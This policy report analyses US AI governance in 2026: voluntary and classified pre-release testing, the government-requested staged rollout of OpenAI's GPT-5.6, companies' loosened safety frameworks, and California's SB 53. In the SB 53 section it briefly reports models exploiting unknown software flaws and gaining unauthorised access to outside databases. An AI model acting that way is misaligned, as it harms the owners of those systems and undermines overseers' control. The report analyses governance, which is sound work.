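Under the four-part test, the new duties came after the institute was created and made direct use of it. They partly harmed its safety aim, mainly by reducing what the public can learn about American models. Its reports on those models would also have stopped if Lutnick had closed the institute, so the redirection did extra harm only if the institute could otherwise have survived with its old duties. The new mission also gave the centre little security. Within a year of receiving it, the centre lost a director and, for a time, its right to publish.

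## Voluntary government testing before release

CAISI tests American models before release only with the companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, in August 2024, when they signed memoranda of understanding with what was then the AI Safety Institute. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it. The institute could test major new models before and after release, but it could not block their release.

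In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that they provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research. The department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. The voluntary approach had done well at getting access to models. Two years earlier, most of the developers that agreed at Bletchley to early testing had reportedly not yet given the British institute access to theirs.

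The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that voluntary tests were already sufficient, since developers could show CAISI an unusually capable model a few weeks before release without any new law. It predicted that a compulsory checkpoint would "inevitably become a tool of political power".

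### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on voluntary government testing of AI models in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

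Its third section sets out the procedure, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. They consult the Commerce Department and White House advisers.
2. They set a threshold on these tests. The NSA's director decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
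3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
4. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that follows every step could wait well over 30 days before selling to the public. Press reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

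The order uses a test of ability instead of the compute threshold in Biden's order. This avoids the drift described earlier, because a developer can't escape a hacking test by training more efficiently. But developers could calculate whether a model would exceed 10^26 operations, whereas they can't look up a classified score. The new order is also narrower, since its tests cover only hacking, while Biden's reporting duty also concerned weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control.

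The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if officials treated the framework as a licensing requirement, a company could not win in court merely by citing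 the disclaimer.

### OpenAI's staged release

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, before the new framework was finished, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked a US AI company to restrict a model before launch.

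OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot, another reason was that a slower release would let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

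On Friday 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper versions only to the approved partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had previewed the models for the government and was starting with a limited release "at their request". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company would send officials the names of customers and officials would give feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the "long-term default".

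OpenAI did not put Sol in the highest category for hacking under its own safety framework. When the company tested Sol on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government therefore asked for more caution than that framework required for Sol.

Altman and other executives then negotiated with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI made many changes during them. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

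### Why a company would agree

No law required OpenAI to accept the request, but refusing would have been risky. Lutnick had just shown that he could take a rival's models off the market with a letter. OpenAI also had government business to lose, including a Pentagon contract for classified work that it had signed soon after officials turned on Anthropic over its own contract. Refusal would also have been conspicuous because five leading developers had by then agreed to government testing and the press was already reporting the request.

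Such a request can work without a legal duty behind it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that waiting two weeks costs a company $50 million, and that an order to withdraw a model after launch would cost it $500 million. If waiting removes the risk of an order, refusing makes financial sense only when the chance of an order is below 10 percent. Before 12 June 2026, an American company could reasonably have put that chance near zero because its own government had never ordered a model withdrawn, but few companies would have been so confident after that date.

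If competitors also hold back their best models, customers have fewer alternatives, and waiting might cost the company only $20 million. It should then refuse only if the chance of an order is below 4 percent. These figures are invented, and waiting may not remove the risk at all. Lutnick restricted Fable even though Anthropic had let government testers examine its safeguards before launch.

Altman's explanation to employees fits this reasoning. The Information reported that he told them the limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, which suggests he thought refusing would delay the wide release. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary, and it may have shared some of the officials' concern. Anthropic had chosen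 on its own in April to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, so the pressure can only be inferred from the circumstances, though the inference is fairly strong.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. The order classifies the tests, and the threshold is also classified, but the framework is not. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration would not "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

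On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. Companies that were not invited received no official information about its contents.

What the public knows comes mostly from leaks to Axios, which Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects. Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that sued for the document. According to those reports, the framework:

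- covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either part of that description;
- leaves out open models altogether;
- restricts the developer's own employees from using the model during the 30-day review;
- keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access to it;
- divides the review among officials in several parts of the administration.

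Excluding open models leaves a serious gap if the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals. A voluntary American framework could hardly bind Chinese developers, but this one also leaves out American developers who publish their weights, and nobody can recall a model after its weights are published.

Secrecy may also help the largest companies, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up can't plan for rules it hasn't seen, while three of its biggest competitors helped to revise them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak evidence of capture. The three companies acted to influence the text, but nothing shows that they asked for it to stay secret, and OpenAI had openly objected to the kind of process the text might make permanent.

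Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It sued on 1 September. Within two weeks the government released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

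### Conner's case that this is licensing

De facto licensing means that a company needs the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires a licence. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, believes the United States now has such a system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare on 13 October, listed things outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

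*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But it argues that the administration now acts much like a licensing authority, because it decides what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may have it. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models serve as a threat to every other developer, and that officials, whatever they called it, were approving a product when they gave GPT-5.6 a "green light" in July.

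Conner worries most about favouritism. In his hypothetical examples, officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, provided they disclose their use of the power and courts can review it.

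Some people with quite different politics agree with the label. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who had criticised compute thresholds in 2024, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Just Security argued that a compulsory permit would need statutory backing and that courts would quickly block one without it. The informality therefore looks useful to officials, because a court has nothing to block when a company accepts a request.

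The label fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI had a finished product, wanted to sell it, and waited for officials to agree. It is harder to judge whether the label describes a whole system, because the public evidence consists mainly of one forced withdrawal and one request that a company accepted. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July, but giving early access is not the same as asking permission. The best test would be a developer launching a covered model without waiting for consent. If officials did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as in law. That outcome is less likely because Jeffrey Kessler warned Congress in July that his bureau had tools for dealing with companies that did not come forward.

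The government has disclosed little since Conner's Lawfare article. By early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a test result reflects the judgement of scientists or political staff.

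### The case for early access and for secrecy

The simplest defence of these events is that they served the purpose of the 2024 agreements. The institute's founders wanted the government to examine powerful models before the public could use them. In June 2026 officials examined GPT-5.6, the developer made changes in response, and the model came out two weeks later. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, called the June order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. Even Protect Democracy wants rigorous tests of frontier models, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

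Giving trusted partners early access to a model can also reduce harm directly. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain the software can use it to find and repair them before the model's wider release. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published a list of what the partners fixed in June, so it is unknown how much this achieved.

Under the four-part test, the 2024 agreements came first, and the government reused them when it renegotiated them in May 2026. Their link to the GPT-5.6 request is looser. OpenAI described its preview for officials as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, which probably includes the testing agreement, but the request came from White House offices, not CAISI. It is doubtful that the request harmed the safety aim, since the delay gave officials more time to test. Even without an earlier agreement, officials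 would probably have made the same request, because they were alarmed about Mythos and had export-control powers. But they might have needed longer than 13 days to approve the model if nobody in government had practised testing one.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A detailed description of the attacks a model can carry out would help people who want to carry them out. Developers could also train their models on published test questions.

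That defence does not cover the rest of the framework. Knowing how long a review lasts, which official signs off on it, or what a company must do to become a trusted partner does not help an attacker. The White House official who explained the decision to Axios did not claim otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the tests classified while NIST publishes criteria for trusted partners, which would protect dangerous findings and still tell companies how to qualify. Publishing the procedure seems to add only a minor risk that companies would exploit it, for example by timing a request to catch reviewers unprepared.

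### Compulsory and arbitrary

Critics often complain that testing has become both compulsory and arbitrary, but either can be true without the other. The reporting duty Biden imposed was compulsory, yet any developer could read the threshold and know whether it applied. In June 2026, OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had no published standard to meet.

| Arrangement | Could the company refuse? | Did it know the standard in advance? |
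|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements of 2024 | Yes | There was no standard to pass |
| Biden's reporting duty | No | Yes, 10^26 operations |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | No |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | In law, yes | No |
| Framework of August 2026 | In law, yes | Participants know the procedure, but the threshold is classified |

The James Madison Institute objects to compulsion, so its objection would apply even if officials published and followed every rule. The Cato Institute (2026) objected in August to arbitrariness, citing hidden criteria and unnamed partners. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, raised the same concern, saying that companies faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS). Conner makes both objections, but arbitrariness seems to trouble him more, since he would accept a power to restrict models if Congress wrote it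 with safeguards.

The two complaints call for different remedies. Publishing the framework would let companies check whether officials had treated them like their competitors, but it would not make refusal safer. A binding promise not to punish refusal would make testing voluntary again, though officials could still choose trusted partners for political reasons. A statute that made testing openly compulsory and required published criteria and a right of appeal would satisfy most of Conner's demands but none of the James Madison Institute's.

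The evidence for arbitrariness is also stronger than the evidence for compulsion. Officials have confirmed that they are withholding the framework, and they restricted two companies' models in June, before it existed. Showing compulsion would require knowing what would have happened to a company that refused, and OpenAI did not refuse.

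## Companies' voluntary safety commitments

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The industry made most of its safety promises earlier and in public, in the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' own safety frameworks. A company can break such a promise, but the promise can also work against safety in less obvious ways. Politicians may cite it as a reason not to legislate, or turn it into a weak law. The company may loosen it, and its opponents may use the promise as evidence in court.

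### How well companies kept their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments, including Apple, which joined the original 15 in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what each company had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent.

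The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent (17 × 16 / 5), which is close to the overall average. The low figure therefore mostly reflects companies that had published nothing relevant. Some of them may have good security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Scoring companies on what they publish works much better for promises to publish something, because a company that published nothing has not kept such a promise.

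The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published one, and Google DeepMind had updated its own. But a company could keep this promise by publishing a framework that committed it to very little.

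### Promises in place of laws

On 29 September 2026 the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it adds only that turning these steps into law "may make sense" later.

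House Speaker Mike Johnson had lunch with Trump and the executives that day. Asked afterwards about regulation, he praised the industry's voluntary "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but did not commit to any bill. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

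On the day the White House released the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. The bill would almost certainly have failed that day even without the Joint Commitment. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, had already reported that morning, before the document came out, that negotiations were stuck. Warner also asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. The Republican Ted Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and did nothing about the "patchwork" of state laws. The Joint Commitment may matter more in later debates, because a legislator who wants to avoid a vote can now cite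 it.

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI made a more direct attempt to substitute voluntary agreements for state rules. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, it proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI argued that this would spare companies duplicate and inconsistent rules, which are a real burden. But CAISI's agreements set no standard that a model has to pass, so a company could have replaced a legal duty with a promise to cooperate. California's final law contains a much narrower version, which lets developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if the state has found it at least equivalent to its own.

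### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasoned that its own restraint prevents less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

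The reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding help that criminals can already get from another model does little good. But if several companies adopt similar clauses, each could weaken its safeguards in response to the least careful developer, which would in effect set the standard for all of them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would score 10 on some scale and a careless competitor releases a comparable model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective, and a third company with the same clause could then do the same. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

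Anthropic had included a similar exception in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024. In February 2026 it made a larger change. Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training more capable models if it could not keep up with the safeguards they required. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Time, 2026), Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

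Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that the strictest safeguards in the old policy were very hard for one company to achieve alone, that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. The new policy added some duties, including regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic released the policy on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company over its military contract, but the reasons it gave concerned competitors, not the Pentagon.

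The two texts weaken a promise in different ways. Outsiders can often observe the competitor's action that triggers OpenAI's clause, but they cannot check Anthropic's condition, which depends on its leaders' opinion of their position in the race. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would actually be in the lead at any time, and the rest would have made no promise to delay. The Seoul commitments, which both companies signed, contain no exception for what competitors do, but they let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can revise its framework and still claim to honour the commitments.

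Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to be easy to agree on because nobody had to act until danger appeared. The disadvantage, as the revisions show, is that a company learns how hard its promise is to keep only when the danger is close, and it can still change the promise then. Companies may also keep some of the public trust they gained from the original wording, since far more people hear about a pledge than read its later versions.

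### California's duty to follow a self-written framework

SB 53 was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers above its compute and revenue thresholds must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

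California's AI safety law developed directly from the companies' voluntary frameworks. Legislators wrote in its findings that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The commitments therefore set a precedent for a law that was at least intended to serve their original aim.

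The law specifies the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of its content to the company, so a company that makes specific promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Suppose a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for four weeks before release. If it releases five models a year and has a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise each time, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 41 percent. If it promises "appropriate" testing instead, it could run the same tests with almost no risk of a violation.

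The main reason to avoid that risk is probably the prospect of a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules, rather than the fine. Five releases a year, each with a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, give an expected annual cost of $500,000, or a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the duty. A public finding would cost the company much more in lost business and perhaps in later lawsuits.

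An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this. Fortune reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the company called the relevant wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI was defending itself by interpreting a rule it had written.

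Companies can also separate their legal duties from their ambitions. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This separation lets a company experiment in the voluntary text without fear of a fine, but it also suggests that companies will tend to limit their enforceable promises to those they are sure they can keep. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

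Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's reliance on disclosure, arguing that it leaves companies room to experiment while the state collects the information it needs to deal with risks as they emerge. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

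The most detailed study of California's law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), prepared for the Carnegie Endowment and published in November 2026, about a year after the law passed. The study found documented cases from that year of risks that had been hypothetical, with models discovering and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California in 2025. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but finds that much of the verification still has to be built. California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.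 According to the study, one of California's early choices in carrying out the law is how detailed a framework should be. If officials accept general statements in the first few frameworks, they will find it harder to demand precise ones later, because companies will treat the accepted versions as the standard.

### A state law as a national ceiling

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In an order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace many of them. Those who wanted to displace state laws then had to say what should replace them, and SB 53 was an obvious candidate because the industry could accept it and the law's supporters could hardly call it worthless.

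Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against using SB 53 as a federal standard. The group mainly objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

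As a state law, SB 53 sets a minimum. Other states can demand audits or set stricter limits, and California can add to its own law, as it did in September 2026 when it created a certification system for independent AI auditors. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the registry of auditors must be operating by January 2029. If Congress copied SB 53 into a federal law that barred states from going further, the same text would set a maximum, and people who had supported a weak law as a first step would have supplied the wording that prevented a stronger one. Volokh's voters who wanted only simple cameras made a similar mistake, except that their first step led to more surveillance than they wanted.

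State frontier AI laws are a poor example of a regulatory patchwork. AEI found that California, New York and Illinois had built theirs around the same elements, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on published frameworks. Supporters of a single federal standard have a fair point about cost, since a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. But the more the states agree, the less a company gains from replacing their laws with a federal copy, unless the purpose is to stop states from changing those laws later. Congress had not enacted such a standard by early December 2026, so the danger that it would lock in the current rules remains a prediction.

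### Statements that become evidence

On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

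Those warnings helped to create the first instruments, because governments in 2023 were more willing to act once developers had admitted the danger. If the same admissions now help plaintiffs, a company's lawyers have good reason to advise saying less. David Sacks had already used Anthropic's description of Mythos against the company during the export-control dispute in June. There is no evidence yet that either episode has led a company to tone down its warnings. The plaintiffs also want AI to be safe and are hardly trying to undermine that aim, and any harm to it would come from companies disclosing less.

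Wildeford sees the link between promises and lawsuits as an advantage. Courts often judge negligence by what similar companies normally do. Once most developers test for dangerous capabilities, a developer that skips the tests is easier to sue, even if it never promised to run them and no new law requires them.

A safety promise that goes beyond common practice exposes a company to a legal risk that competitors avoid by promising nothing. Suppose two companies skip the same test and similar accidents follow. If only one had promised to run the test, only its victims have a broken promise to show a jury. Aviation law deals with part of this problem by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. California has taken a smaller step by exempting incident reports under SB 53 from public-records requests, but that exemption does not by itself stop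 a plaintiff from seeking the same facts in court.

Some proposals would protect companies much more. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had private bodies approved by the attorney general certify models as safe. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, developers could have used the certificate to protect themselves against civil claims. The institute also said developers would certify their own models, which is inaccurate, but its concern is reasonable because developers would have chosen among the certifying bodies and might have preferred a lenient one, much as bond issuers can choose among rating agencies.

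### Evidence of industry influence

The RAND study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no rules, weak rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information.

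These numbers count how many experts named each channel, so they do not measure how much any channel changed policy. The interviews also took place before Trump's second term and SB 53. The interviews are most useful as a record of what informed people expected, and their expectation that rules would be weak has held up fairly well.

The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but that 15 months later the company lobbied against SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

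Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires an action by the industry and a connection between that action and the result. The lobbying meets the first requirement, but its connection to the result is less certain because there was another reason to narrow the law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on evidence about AI's actual capabilities, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces the working group behind the 2025 expert report to that request. Legislators who followed the experts would have ended up with a law based on disclosure even without the lobbying. But Newsom's veto came after heavy industry opposition, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

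People also move between the companies and those who study them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's expert group and contributed to the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, went to the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The study discloses all of this. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to do such work. These moves are a reason to check whether the study's recommendations serve the companies' interests, but they aren't evidence that anyone slanted the recommendations.

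### Voluntary practice as a stage in lawmaking

The best general reply to these criticisms is Wildeford's argument that most workable safety law starts as voluntary practice. Early airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations, and federal rules later drew on those standards. In AI, a company's own policy comes first, then a joint commitment with governments, then an industry best practice, and finally a law if companies ignore the practice or it proves insufficient. Legislators who skip these stages may write rules that fail or backfire. Wildeford cites the delays that the National Environmental Policy Act has caused for clean energy.

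SB 53 is good evidence for this view. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California required large developers to have one. Without examples to copy, legislators would have had to work out for themselves what a framework should contain, and they might have failed or taken much longer.

In aviation, however, much of the learning that Wildeford describes happened after the government could already ground a plane. Congress required federal licensing of pilots and certification of aircraft in 1926, only 12 years after the first scheduled passenger airline began flying. Wildeford also doubts that AI will allow decades of gradual improvement, partly because a first disaster might be too large to learn from. Companies also withdraw from promises when circumstances change, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for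 weapons.

If voluntary practice does lead towards law, later commitments should generally be firmer than earlier ones. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is firmer in one respect. In 2023, the companies promised internal and external security testing before release (CNAS, 2023). The new text adds independent audits, which could show whether a company does what its framework describes. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, also thought self-imposed rules and some form of certification could start the process, and that state legislatures might then learn from them.

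The 2026 commitment is a weaker step toward legislation than the 2023 one. In 2023 the companies meant their promises to last until regulation replaced them, and officials said they would seek that regulation. In 2026 the signatories said only that codifying the commitment might make sense at some point. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share offerings in history would really put safety ahead of their share price.

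On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The incident alerts could be valuable because developers may learn from one another's accidents. In most other respects the text is a step back from the Seoul commitments, in which companies accepted a deadline for their frameworks and promised to stop if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds.

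Neither document has so far replaced a law that was about to pass, and neither commits anyone to writing a law. The independent audits are most likely to become law, since California has already decided to certify auditors. But the state's registry may not open until 2029, and until then companies can largely choose who audits them and what the auditors see.

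## Who decides what evaluations measure and who may run them

Several AI companies promised independent audits in September 2026. Those audits depend on who decides what the auditors test, how much they can see of the models and internal records, and what they may publish. Whoever makes those decisions can change an evaluation's purpose while keeping its staff and methods. For example, a government can test a model's political views with the same tools that measure its willingness to help with weapons, and a company that controls publication can use an inspection mainly to reassure the public.

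### Political tests

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if the models satisfy two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning that its answers to factual questions are accurate and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, meaning that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

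Trump's order cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, and another model that had told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. That is a reasonable position for a customer, since an agency can't rely on a model that gets history wrong by design.

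The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued guidance that December. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts but set no common test or pass mark. Vendors mostly have to supply documents, such as a model card (a summary of how a model works and where it fails), and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for bias test results. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing its model.

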